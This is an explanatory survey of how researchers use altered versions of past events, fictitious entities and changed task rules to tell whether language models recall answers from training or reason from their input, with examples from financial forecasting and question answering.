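# Testing language models on altered past events to separate recall from reasoning

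## What an altered-past test is and why it is needed

An altered-past test checks whether a language model bases an answer on the text it receives or recalls the answer from its training. Researchers change something about a real event, then ask the model the same question about the original and changed versions. If the change should reverse the answer but the answer stays the same, recall is a likely reason. Much of this work comes from finance, where people routinely test forecasting methods on old data.

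A backtest runs a forecasting or trading method on past data as if the outcome were still unknown. With an ordinary statistical method, the researcher mostly has to keep later data out of the input. A language model also has information stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which retain much of what the training text contained. Researchers call this stored information parametric memory, to distinguish it from information in the prompt. The model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. For an event well before that date, the training text probably included both the news and later articles about how it affected the share price.

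On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and the next day its shares traded up by roughly 318%. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) tested Llama-3.3-70B, a model with a December 2023 cutoff, with a recall query, which names an event or date but supplies no evidence. The query contained Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date of the jump, and the model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If this model is shown the loan announcement and correctly predicts that the shares will rise, its success may therefore reflect only recall.

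Lookahead bias is the distortion that arises when a forecast about a past date uses information from after that date. In its older form, the later information is in the data, as when a third-quarter forecast uses a fourth-quarter figure. With a language model, it can be in the weights even when the input contains no later information. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, give the example of a housing article from 2007. A model trained only on text up to that point might classify the article as optimistic, while a model whose training covered the crash of 2008 might classify it as negative. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, call this second form parametric look-ahead bias. *Agentic Trading* (2026) defines the bias broadly enough to cover both forms, as inadvertent access to future information during training or evaluation.

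Asking only about events after a model's training cutoff prevents it from recalling the outcomes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about a SpaceX launch. The model's cutoff is November 30, 2023, the question date is December 12, 2023, and the resolution date, when the outcome became known, is March 14, 2024, so the outcome cannot be in the model's weights. But a new model has only a short stretch of events after its cutoff, which is often too little to tell skill from luck. Each later model also has a later cutoff, so it may have seen the outcomes of last year's questions in training. Altered-past tests are an attempt to make some use of these older events.

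### One event, altered

Corvane, an invented manufacturer, reports a record annual profit on March 3, 2022, and its shares rise 8% the next day. A researcher gives the report to a model with a December 2023 training cutoff and asks whether the shares will rise or fall on March 4. The model correctly answers "rise", but the answer alone does not show whether the model inferred it from the report or recalled it from memory.

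The researcher now rewrites the report so that Corvane has made a record loss. She also changes the sentences that depend on the profit, about the higher dividend and the chief executive's pleased remarks, but keeps the name, the date and the question. The result is an altered scenario, a version of a real past event in which chosen facts have been changed. The model can respond to it in three ways.

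- It answers "fall". The forecast followed the altered report, so the input can move it. This does not establish that the first answer came from the report, because there the report and the memory agreed and either would have produced "rise". Nor does it take much reasoning: a crude association between the word "loss" and falling shares is enough.
- It answers "rise" again, repeating the real outcome against the text. Recall explains this well, but so would a general lean towards "rise", or an upbeat paragraph about next year that the researcher forgot to change. Running the same loss report under the name of a firm that does not exist helps here. If the answer is still "rise", memory of Corvane is probably not the cause.
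- It does neither. It may answer "unchanged", or decline to answer, or object that Corvane in fact made a profit that year. The objection is about as clear a sign of recall as one could ask for, and a scoring rule that counts only "rise" and "fall" will miss it.

Nobody observed what Corvane's shares would have done after a loss, and no scoring rule can fix that. "Fall" is the expected answer rather than a recorded fact, because shares sometimes rise when a loss is smaller than investors feared. The alteration therefore has to be strong enough that a sensible reader would expect the forecast to reverse.

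The facts of the event are only one of the things a researcher can alter. The main options, applied to Corvane, are these:

- the facts of the event, as when the profit becomes a loss;
- the names, so that the report concerns a fictitious firm, or carries a placeholder where the name stood (removing names, dates and other identifying details is masking);
- the date, so that the same report appears to come from 2012 or from last month;
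- the rules of the task, as when the prompt stipulates a market in which investors sell on good news;
- the instruction to the model, which might forbid it to use anything from after March 3, 2022, with the report itself untouched.

The expected result depends on the alteration. If the profit has been changed to a loss, an unchanged forecast is suspicious. When only the name is changed, the forecast should mostly stay the same because the profit is still a profit, so a changed forecast needs explaining.

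### Origin in question answering

The method is older than its use in forecasting. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, studied systems that answer a question from a supplied passage. In the example that opens their paper, the question was whom the United States fought in the First World War, and the passage said that the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. When they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage, the model still answered "Germany".

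They did this automatically and at scale, swapping people, dates, numbers, organisations and places. They then kept only the questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage, which matters because a model that got the original wrong has no remembered answer to fall back on, or at least none that the test can detect. The response to the altered passage fell into one of three classes: the original answer, the substitute answer, or something else. From the first two they computed a memorization ratio,

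$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of original answers and $p_s$ the share of substitute answers.

The ratio depended heavily on whether the model had seen the question or its answer in training. For a model fine-tuned on the question set Natural Questions, it was 29.5% on those same questions, 27.1% on new questions whose answers had occurred in the training set, and 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not. The ratio on familiar material also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. Adding altered passages to the training data lowered the ratio on the training questions to 2.6%, so training had largely created the habit of ignoring the passage and could largely remove it. These models were small by present standards, and the percentages do not carry over to current ones.

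The "something else" class contained several kinds of answer. Longpre and colleagues read 40 such answers from their main type of substitution and found that nearly half appeared nowhere in the passage. A few were the original answer in different words ("the astros" for "the Houston Astros"), which strict matching had failed to count as recall. Some of the altered passages were also faulty. Human graders picked out the intended answer in 82% of the altered passages, compared with 91% of the originals. The ratio leaves out this whole class, so a model can have a ratio near zero and still fail often, which is roughly what happened with models that pick their answer directly out of the passage.

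A follow-up, *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), tested models that read several passages at once. The models still showed 2–15% memorization when the researchers altered every passage, and they favoured the original answers when only some passages were altered. Results from a partial alteration are therefore hard to interpret, since the model may be following the unaltered evidence.

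Other researchers then extended the method. Wu and colleagues (2023) changed the rules of familiar tasks, and Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026), in *MemoReason*, paired real documents with fictitious twins. In forecasting, Lee and colleagues proposed in July 2025 to generate counterfactual versions of past events, so that questions from before the cutoff could be used for training again. That October, *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) altered the news and market data that trading systems receive, and *Fake Date Tests* (2026) used false dates in macroeconomic forecasting. The test is harder to score in forecasting because the answer, such as the fall in Corvane's shares, has to be inferred, whereas the right answer "Taiwan" appears in the altered passage.

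### Three meanings of "counterfactual"

Papers on this subject use "counterfactual" to mean three different things, and readers who confuse them will misread many results.

In most altered-past tests, "counterfactual" means only that the input is contrary to fact. The model receives the loss report as if it were news and treats it as a new problem. Knowing what really happened to Corvane has no legitimate use in solving it.

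In philosophy and in the study of causation, a counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened. For example, given that Corvane's shares rose 8% on a record profit, how would they have moved if it had reported a loss? The real outcome is evidence here, because a jump that large suggests that investors had not expected the profit, and their expectations would affect how they reacted to a loss. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) splits this kind of reasoning into three steps: infer the hidden state from what was observed (abduction), change the one thing in question (intervention), and work out the result (prediction).

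One of their computer programs takes a visible number x and a hidden whole number r between 2 and 8. If x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Suppose the program returned 23 for x = 20, and a model is asked what it would have returned for x = 10 with the same r. The model must first infer that r was 3, then calculate 3 − 10 = −7. If the question gives r, the model only has to run the program. Models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, both from 2025, lost 25–40% in accuracy when they had to infer r.

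Vashishtha and colleagues object that many studies, including Wu's, use the word "counterfactual" for problems without any hidden state, though they grant that much of this work did not aim to study causation. Their criticism of the label is fair, but altered inputs can still test for recall, because that test needs no abduction. The criticism does matter for how the prompt is worded. "Suppose Corvane had reported a loss" arguably leads the model to start from the real history, which the test is meant to exclude. Presenting the loss report as the day's news avoids this problem.

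Some questions about what would have happened also have no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions, including what would have followed if smartphones had never caught on, and graded the causal explanation instead of the conclusion. GPT-5.4 judged the answers, and the best of the six models tested, GPT-5.5, scored 64.62 out of 100. Some answers strayed from the premise, which may involve memory, but the score also reflects every other weakness in the explanation, so it cannot measure recall.

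The third meaning concerns the training data and not the prompt. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, asked how much better a model predicts a text when that text was part of its training. For a text x they define

$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big].$$

S is a random subset of the available training documents, A(S) is the model trained on it, and M is the model's accuracy in predicting each next token (a word or piece of a word) of x. The first term averages M over models trained with x, and the second averages it over models trained without x. A score of 0.2 means that training on x raised accuracy on it by 20 percentage points.

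This is a cleaner comparison than any change to a prompt because it varies the memory itself, but it is far too expensive for large models. One pair of models is not enough, because chance differences between training runs are much larger than the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, of about 112 million parameters each, for each of three text collections. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, needed 50 retrained models to score 50 short passages for a single random seed. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) held out each item only five times because of the cost of training. The method also requires the training data, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and outsiders seldom have that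 data for a commercial model.

Some versions need less compute. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, trained the same way on a random split of the data, gives an estimate that is noisy but correct on average. Tiwari and colleagues avoid retraining by comparing how probable a passage's ending is after its own beginning with how probable it is after random other beginnings. Their measure correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorization on the 50 passages. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) worked at the largest scale, with matched models of up to 8 billion parameters, one trained on a standard corpus and the other on the same corpus plus inserted texts. The largest corpus was 500 billion tokens, against 15 trillion for Llama 3.

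Even with unlimited computing power, the formula would not quite answer the forecaster's question, because it measures the effect of only one document. Dozens of articles would have reported the rise in Corvane's shares. If one is removed, the models still learn about the rise from the rest, so the score is low even though every model recalls the event. Zhang and colleagues designed the formula this way to filter out common knowledge. Among texts with near-duplicates in their news collection, the score did fall as the number of copies grew (a correlation of −0.39).

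A forecaster would need a model trained without any text from after the date of the forecast. *DatedGPT* (2026) comes close, with a family of models whose training data ends at successive years. It compares headline-based return forecasts from a model whose data ended the year before with forecasts from the latest model in the family. In another such family, PIT-4B, each unit by which the latest model's signal exceeded the earlier model's was associated with an extra return of 40.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Nobody trading at the time could have had that predictive power. Few researchers can train a family of models for every question. Most have one finished model whose training data they cannot inspect, and they can vary only the prompt.

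## Why a correct answer about the past cannot by itself show reasoning

The researcher with the Corvane report wants the forecast her model would have made if its training text had stopped on March 3, 2022, but she gets one from a model whose training text ran to December 2023. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, she cannot recover the first forecast from the second, however she words the prompt.

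### The forecast wanted and the forecast observed

Let $I_t$ be the information available at the forecast date t, and $I_{\text{all}}$ that information plus everything that came out later. The task $Q_t$ is an instruction together with input from t or earlier, such as Corvane's report. Training turns a body of text into parameters. The finished model has parameters $\theta = \theta(I_{\text{all}})$, while $\theta_t = \theta(I_t)$ stands for the parameters that the same training procedure would have produced from text up to t alone. The wanted decision is

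$$Y_t^\star = \delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t, \varnothing) = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} S_{\theta_t}(y; Q_t, \varnothing),$$

and the observed decision is

$$Y_{\text{LLM}} = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t, \varnothing) = \arg\max_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} S_{\theta}(y; Q_t, \varnothing).$$

$\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers, here "rise" and "fall". S is the score the model gives to an answer y, and the decision rule δ picks the answer with the highest score. The empty-set sign means the prompt has no extra instruction, such as one to ignore later data. The two lines differ only in the parameters.

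In this notation, training is deterministic, so one body of text always gives the same parameters. Real training runs differ by chance, so the target forecast is a distribution of forecasts, which is no easier to recover than a single one.

### Tasks that hindsight can change

The gap between the two decisions matters only for some tasks. Lopez-Lira and colleagues call a task future-invariant if $\delta_{\theta_t}(Q_t, \varnothing) = \delta_{\theta}(Q_t, \varnothing)$, meaning that later information does not change the answer, and future-variant if the two decisions differ. Copying a company's name out of the 2007 housing article is normally future-invariant, but judging the article's tone is future-variant if knowledge of the 2008 crash changes the answer from "optimistic" to "negative".

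One practical test is to ask whether an analyst's answer would differ if she knew what happened next. It probably would not if she were asked for names, dates, reported figures or word counts, but it could if she were asked to assess sentiment, make forecasts, judge importance, or even decide whether two documents are similar. A model trained on accounts of the financial crisis may pick out the risks that later materialised when asked to "extract all risks mentioned in this 2007 earnings call", even though the task looks like copying. Plain extraction can also fail if the model reports a figure it has memorised instead of the printed one.

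The definition depends only on the answer, not on how the model reached it. If the model with the earlier cutoff would also have answered "rise" for Corvane, the task counts as future-invariant even if the finished model recalled the answer. But nobody can check without $\theta_t$ whether the earlier model would have answered the same way.

### Two models with the same answers

Two models could both answer "rise" to Corvane's profit report, one by inferring it from the record profit and the other, which is poor at reading accounts, by recalling the news coverage of March 4. With an earlier training cutoff, the first would still have answered "rise", but the second might have answered "fall". Their identical answers don't show this difference, and testing more events does not help by itself. Over 500 past reports, the second model could give the same answers as the first, including the same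 mistakes, because recall is also imperfect.

The formal proof covers prompts that try to restrict the model to what was known at an earlier date. Suppose the researcher adds such an instruction and observes the answer y. For any two possible answers, Lopez-Lira and colleagues construct two worlds that contain the same finished model and the same observed y. In one world, the model with the earlier cutoff would have given the first answer, and in the other it would have given the second. The construction assumes only that, for every answer, some set of parameters produces it, which few would dispute for a large network and a short list of answers. The instruction does not solve the problem because it leaves the weights unchanged and alters how they produce the output in a way the researcher cannot see. Sampling answers at random does not help either, and neither does asking many questions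 and choosing each one based on the previous reply.

A wrong answer is as hard to interpret as a right one. The model may have followed the instruction to ignore later knowledge and made a bad forecast, or it may have imitated what people believed at the time, which it also learned from later text.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that the observed answer, from θ, carries zero information about the answer $\theta_t$ would give. This holds only if we assume nothing about how $\theta_t$ relates to θ. The two models would share a training procedure and all the text up to t, so it is reasonable to expect them to agree fairly often. The proof does establish that outputs alone cannot show whether a model has skill, and that any conclusion about skill rests on an added assumption, which the researcher should state.

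Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, also assume that some things were unpredictable at the time. They split an outcome into the best prediction possible from the information at time t and a remainder ε that this information cannot predict. A forecast that correlates with ε must be using later information. They gave Llama-2 70B the openings of 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked for each firm's risks in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, which forecasting skill cannot explain because the term did not exist when the calls took place.

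Their other test used 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. Given the candidates' biographies, the model picked the winner 70–80% of the time, even where the margin was between 0.5% and 2%. This is good evidence but less conclusive, because Sarkar and Vafa downloaded the biographies from Ballotpedia after the elections, and later edits could account for part of the accuracy. In both tests, a positive result shows leakage, given the assumption, but a negative result does not rule it out.

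### Lower bounds, forgetting and small samples

Every test of memory is one-sided in the same way. Recalling an outcome proves that the model's weights contain it, but failing to recall it may only mean that the prompt needed different wording. A test therefore gives a lower bound on what the model retains. This undermines the common practice of keeping only the cases in which the model fails to identify the firm. Lopez-Lira and colleagues point out that a model that cannot name the company in a masked transcript may still draw on what it retains about the industry or that year's economy.

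Training a model to forget has the same non-identification problem. After further training on a "forgetting" dataset, the model may answer "unknown" when asked about March 4, 2022. The information may be gone, or the model may only have learned to withhold it, and the outputs would be the same either way. To tell which happened, researchers have to find the computations inside the network that carry that information and check whether they are gone.

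Many researchers instead report a long backtest and add a short run of events from after the cutoff as a check. If accuracy is similar in both periods, they conclude that memory played no part. Let Δ be the true gap between accuracy before and after the cutoff. When the later sample is much the smaller, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

$$\text{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{post}}(1 - p_{\text{post}})}{n_{\text{post}}}},$$

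where $p_{\text{post}}$ is the true accuracy after the cutoff and $n_{\text{post}}$ the number of later events. The chance of detecting the gap is roughly

$$\text{Power} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}} - z_{1-\alpha}\right).$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ the threshold for significance, 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

With 100 later events and a true accuracy of 55%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. If memory had raised the earlier accuracy to 60%, the test would detect the gap about 25% of the time. If memory had raised it to 65%, the test would still detect the gap only 64% of the time. Detecting the 5-point gap 80% of the time takes about 600 later events. In finance, a 5-point gap can account for all of a method's apparent skill. Lopez-Lira and colleagues sensibly conclude that a later sample should be the main analysis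 if it is large enough to be informative, and that a smaller one is not reassuring.

Very large gaps show up even in small samples, as in the same authors' tests of numerical recall. But Sarkar and Vafa point out that even a precisely measured gap is ambiguous, because some periods are harder to predict than others. Accuracy may fall after the cutoff because markets became more erratic, or it may hold steady despite heavy recall in the earlier period if the later events were easy to predict.

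### What an altered scenario can identify

The proof also applies to altered-past tests, because an altered report is one more prompt and no collection of prompts recovers $Y_t^\star$. The tests are still useful because they can show that the model's answer depends on a particular part of its input. Let $Q_t'$ be the task with Corvane's loss report in place of the profit report. The researcher compares $\delta_\theta(Q_t, \varnothing)$ with $\delta_\theta(Q_t', \varnothing)$. Both decisions come from the finished model, so she can observe both repeatedly. If the answer changes, and she altered only the profit and what follows from it, then the answer depends on that part of the input.

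Altering a report tests whether a model uses it, which is a narrower question than how well the model would have forecast without knowing the outcome. A model that changes its answer when given a loss report may still have recalled its original answer, "rise", from memory. Conversely, a model may answer "rise" to both reports even though the same model with an earlier training cutoff would have read the profit report correctly. The tested model neglects its input in that case, but this does not show that the version with the earlier cutoff lacked skill.

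An altered-past test can give reason to distrust a method's backtest accuracy, but it cannot correct that figure. If a method was right in 60% of its backtest cases, the test cannot show how often it would have been right at the time. Estimating that requires either events that happened after the model's training data ends or a model trained only on data from before the events.

### Events after the cutoff

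For an event after its knowledge cutoff, the finished model is itself ignorant of the outcome, so its accuracy measures forecasting directly. Ma, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *OracleProto*, write the condition as

$$\kappa_M \le \chi_i < \tau_i.$$

Here $\kappa_M$ is the cutoff of model M, $\chi_i$ is the last date from which the model may see information about question i, and $\tau_i$ is the date on which the answer became known. The rule allows events that have already happened, as long as the model's training stopped before them. If the model can search the web, the evaluator must also keep later pages out. Ma and colleagues tested 27 model configurations on 300 such questions. They limited the search by date and used a second filter to check the content of each result, but an audit still found later information in 1.37% of the remaining results.

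When a model's cutoff is recent, few later events are available to test it on. Ma and colleagues also note that a test on open questions is hard to repeat, because the answers become known and the search results change.

A model's training cutoff is also imprecise. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares declared cutoffs with the dates at which a model's knowledge of events measurably changes. Llama 4 Scout has a declared cutoff of August 2024, but the measured changes fall in January 2023 and March 2024. Grok 4 has a declared cutoff of November 2024 and measured changes in that month and in January 2025. Grok 4's pattern is more worrying for a forecaster, because a question from December 2024 would fall after the declared cutoff although its answer might be in the weights. Leaving a margin of a few months after the declared cutoff reduces this risk, but it also shortens the already short period from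 which questions can be drawn.

### Models trained on date-limited text

The alternative is to build $\theta_t$. Sarkar and Vafa recommend families of models with "time subscripts", from which a researcher picks the one whose training stopped shortly before the period under study. Their early example is StoriesLM, trained on American newspapers from the first half of the twentieth century. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained the ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT families, for which *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists yearly versions from 1999 to 2024. Other models have much earlier cutoffs. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) cites talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model with a 1930 cutoff. Such a model cannot have memorised anything about Corvane, but it would also understand little of a modern earnings report.

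Even when the main training text has a date limit, later information can leak in through the examples that teach a model to follow instructions, since people or recent models usually write them. For *DatedGPT*, Yan and colleagues built each year's examples from that year's documents and allowed only words from the source document plus a fixed list of connecting words. Sarkar and Vafa describe a subtler leak through the selection of documents. If someone collects old news only about firms that survived until later, the collection over-represents small firms that did well, and a model trained on it will be too optimistic about small firms even though every article is old.

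These models take a lot of computing to train and are weak by current standards. One round of pretraining for the 1.3-billion-parameter *DatedGPT* models took about 2,000 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model, PIT-4B, on a trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a version for the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They argue that a model can now avoid lookahead bias with very little loss of performance, but their own results cast some doubt on this.

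| Model | Training text | Average of seven benchmarks | Physical common sense (PIQA) | Harder science questions (ARC-Challenge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B, 2024 version | date-limited | 58.1 | 78.9 | 35.1 |
| Gemma-3-1B | unrestricted | 58.5 | 74.8 | 38.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | unrestricted | 69.2 | 80.0 | 54.9 |

PIT-4B nearly matches an unrestricted model of its own size on everyday physical reasoning but trails it by almost 20 points on the harder science questions. On average it does about as well as an unrestricted model a quarter of its size. Kelly and colleagues plausibly attribute most of the gap to scale rather than the date limit, but acknowledge that a gap remains on tasks that demand more reasoning.

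Date-limited families allow a direct comparison of the wanted and observed decisions, and for PIT-4B the result depends on how researchers use the model. Kelly and colleagues converted news articles from 2014 to May 2020 into embeddings, the numerical vectors a model uses to represent text, and built monthly stock portfolios from them. The versions trained only on earlier text performed about as well as the final version, and one did better. Kelly and colleagues suggest that exposure to later text may rearrange embeddings without making them better at predicting returns. In the headline test of *DatedGPT*, however, the same models gained from hindsight. The Sharpe ratio, average return per unit of volatility, rose from 3.37 to 3.52 with the latest version. A small bias in one application is therefore not evidence that the bias will be small in another.

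Comparisons between model families are harder to interpret. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) proposes gauging lookahead bias by comparing its date-limited models with unrestricted ones of similar size, such as Qwen-1.5-1.8B-Chat. But the two groups also differ in their training data and methods, so part of any performance gap is unrelated to hindsight.

The same difficulty limits what any date-limited model can show about a commercial one. $Y_t^\star$ depends on the training procedure, so PIT-4B gives only the forecast it would have made itself at the time. To learn what a much larger commercial model would have forecast for Corvane in March 2022, its developer would have to retrain it on text that ends at that date.

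## Controlled tests with changed rules and replaced facts

Researchers can't check a forecast from Corvane's altered report against a known correct answer, but they can check answers to other altered problems. If they change the number base of a sum, or the dates a model uses to work out an interval, they can calculate the right answer and count the model's mistakes. These tests don't involve forecasting, but they let researchers examine more closely how parametric memory affects an answer.

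### Familiar tasks under changed rules

An influential early set of such tests comes from Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They describe a task as a function

$$f_w : X \to Y,$$

which turns an input x into an output y under a "world" w, meaning the conditions that the task takes for granted. In the default world, addition uses base 10 and the first item of a Python list has position 0. A changed world alters one such condition but leaves the general method of solution the same. A model that has learned the method should do about equally well in both worlds, provided they are equally hard. A model that has mostly learned the usual results should do worse in the changed one.

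In base 10, 27 + 35 is 62. In base 9 it is 63, because 7 and 5 make one nine, which is carried, and three units. Wu and colleagues tested the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on 1,000 sums of two-digit numbers. It got 100% right in base 10 and 23.4% in base 9. When the prompt told it to think step by step, it got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9.

A low score could also mean that the model did not understand the instruction to use base 9. To test for this, Wu and colleagues added comprehension checks, which are easier questions whose answers also depend on which rule applies. For addition, they asked which number follows a given one. The number after 28 is 29 in base 10 but 30 in base 9. GPT-4 got 90% of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding can explain only a small part of a 60-point drop. The results are less clear for weaker models. GPT-3.5 passed the check only 56% of the time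 in base 11, so its accuracy of about 3% on the sums may reflect poor arithmetic or a misunderstood instruction.

GPT-4 did worse in the changed world on all 11 tasks. The figures below are percentages, and all come from the step-by-step prompt except those for writing programs, which has no step-by-step version. A range means the task was changed in several ways.

| Task | Default world | Changed world | Default accuracy | Changed accuracy | Check |
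|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | base 10 | base 9 | 98.2 | 38.6 | 90.0 |
| Running a program | lists start at 0 | lists start at 1 | 73.5 | 24.8 | 90.9 |
| Writing a program | lists start at 0 | lists start at 1 | 82.5 | 40.5 | as above |
| Finding subject and verb | English word order | five other orders | 76.0 | 66.0–70.0 | 95.0–100.0 |
| Logical deduction | plausible premises | premises against common sense | 98.8 | 82.7 | 97.4 |
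| Placing objects by compass direction | usual axes | axes turned by 180° | 98.0 | 9.0 | 100.0 |
| Drawing an object in code | upright | upside down | 86.0 | 51.0 | 99.0 |
| Fingering guitar chords | standard tuning | one or two strings retuned | 42.5 | 10.0–25.8 | 100.0 |
| Naming a note in a melody | C major | other keys | 64.3 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Judging whether a chess opening is legal | usual set-up | knights and bishops swapped | 87.8 | 53.6 | 100.0 |
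| Completing a trio in the card game SET | usual rule | one rule inverted | 100.0 | 61.0 | 96.0 |

Half of the chess openings were legal, so 53.6% is barely better than guessing. Performance on deduction dropped much less, possibly because a model can undo the change. If premises about dogs become premises about headphones, it can replace "headphones" with "dogs" and solve the original problem.

Familiarity with a base clearly explains some of these drops. Without step-by-step prompting, GPT-4 got 82.3% of sums right in base 8 and 63.0% in base 16, both of which programmers use, but only 38.4% in the much rarer base 11. Longer sums also reduced its accuracy far less in base 10 than in base 9. With step-by-step prompting, it got 83.4% of sums of four-digit numbers right in base 10 but only 14.6% in base 9.

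Equal difficulty is harder to guarantee. Base 11 needs an extra digit, sums in base 9 tend to be longer, and a musician asked for a note in an unusual key may well take the extra step of finding it in the usual key and then transposing it. GPT-4 got 88.4% of base-9 sums right when the prompt included 16 worked examples, so its low scores don't mean it was unable to add in base 9. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and recitation coexist, which seems right, since models that did better on the default tasks mostly did better on the changed ones too.

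These tasks detect memory of how things usually go, which a forecasting model can have without remembering any particular outcome. A model that has read thousands of articles in which prices rise after good news may forecast poorly in a hypothetical market where investors sell on good news, even if it has never read about Corvane.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a model is reasoning because its answer follows the altered premise. Li, Yu and Ettinger (2023), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, gave five early models sentences such as "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them", and compared the probabilities of "fish" and "cabbages" as the food families would give their cats. GPT-3 gave the ending that fit the altered premise, such as "cabbages", the higher probability in 71.3% of the larger set of items, compared with 2.5% when the first sentence stated a fact, such as that cats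 are carnivores.

They then made the second sentence begin "In reality", so that "fish" was correct again although "vegetarians" still appeared nearby. GPT-3's preference for "cabbages" fell to 28.0%, but RoBERTa's only fell from 61.4% to 57.3% and GPT-2's from 53.7% to 51.9%. Those two models had mostly been reacting to the word "vegetarians". Anyone who alters Corvane's report faces the same problem with the word "loss", and can easily check for it with a similar control sentence.

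### Newer models

Nobody appears to have rerun the 11 tasks on recent models, but related tests suggest that some of the gaps have closed. *Investigating the interaction of linguistic and mathematical reasoning in language models* (2025) includes a small set of puzzles in number bases other than 10. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both made mistakes in base 16, whereas GPT-4o and o1-mini solved every problem. At least in code, following an unfamiliar rule is apparently no longer the main difficulty. Vashishtha and colleagues found that QwQ-32B and o4-mini were nearly perfect at working out what an unfamiliar program returns, provided they did not have to infer a hidden value first.

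The results from chess are less encouraging. The rules for moving a piece are the same in every position, so a player who knows them should not break them more often when the board looks strange. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) reports that GPT-5, with moderate reasoning, proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of positions unlike those of normal games, even though it used about five times as many reasoning tokens there as in familiar positions. The paper's comparison with people rests on a simplified experiment in which players had to spot a double check, and GPT-5 is no longer a leading model. The result still shows that unfamiliar input can raise the error rate even when the rules stay the same.

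Another test disguises a known game instead of changing it. In the magic-square version of tic-tac-toe, players pick numbers and win with three that add up to 15, which is equivalent to the ordinary game. Adding 5 to each number makes the winning total 30 and hides the well-known square. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) found that such disguises left performance largely unchanged, apart from scattered declines such as GPT-5 nano's on the version with 5 added. This is evidence that the models do not simply recall board positions. However, their reasoning traces show that they often recognised the hidden game from its rules. Disguising a game is therefore a weaker test than changing a rule, because a model that recognises the game can translate the position back and use whatever it remembers about tic-tac-toe.

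### Real documents and their fictitious twins

A document about a real event raises a more specific worry, namely that the model knows the answer and doesn't need the text. The obvious test is to compare questions about real entities with questions about invented ones. The factual-fictitious gap is accuracy on the former minus accuracy on the latter:

$$G = \text{Acc}_{\text{fact}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{fict}}.$$

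The accuracy gap between factual and fictitious questions means little unless the questions match. Models scored lower on fictitious material in CofCA, a benchmark of multi-step questions about altered passages, but Tighidet and colleagues point out that its factual and fictitious questions came from different sets. If the fictitious questions needed more steps, accuracy would be lower on them even for a model with no relevant memory. Unmatched questions also make it impossible to tell whether a wrong answer is the real-world answer the model remembered, because the fictitious question has no real counterpart.

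GSM-Symbolic had already solved the matching problem in mathematics by filling 100 fixed templates with different names and numbers. Encyclopedia entries are harder to refill than short arithmetic problems because the facts in an entry depend on one another. For MemoReason, published in September 2026, Tighidet and colleagues turned the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics into templates, with 12 questions each, for a total of 1,200. They generated 10 fictitious variants of every document, giving 12,000 fictitious questions.

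They marked each name, date and number as one of 14 types and replaced it with something of the same type. Hand-written rules keep the result coherent:

- If the original has 14 casualties, of whom 9 were injured and 5 died, the new figures must also add up.
- A number in front of a plural noun must be at least 2.
- Events keep their order in time.
- New numbers come from a limited range around the old ones, so that nobody lives to be 800.
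- A place and the name for its inhabitants change together.

A solver picks numbers that satisfy all the rules. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the invented names, and Tighidet and colleagues searched Wikipedia and the web to make sure none of them existed. They also toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would have revealed the real person. The work took 15 annotators about 200 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 also drafted the questions and answers, and people corrected almost half of them.

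Every document has four types of question, which require copying a fact, doing arithmetic, reasoning about time, or making another kind of inference. Each type includes one question whose answer changes with the replacements, one whose answer stays the same, and one that the document doesn't answer, so the model should decline. NeoQA, which uses generated news events, also tests whether models fall back on memory when the documents lack the evidence.

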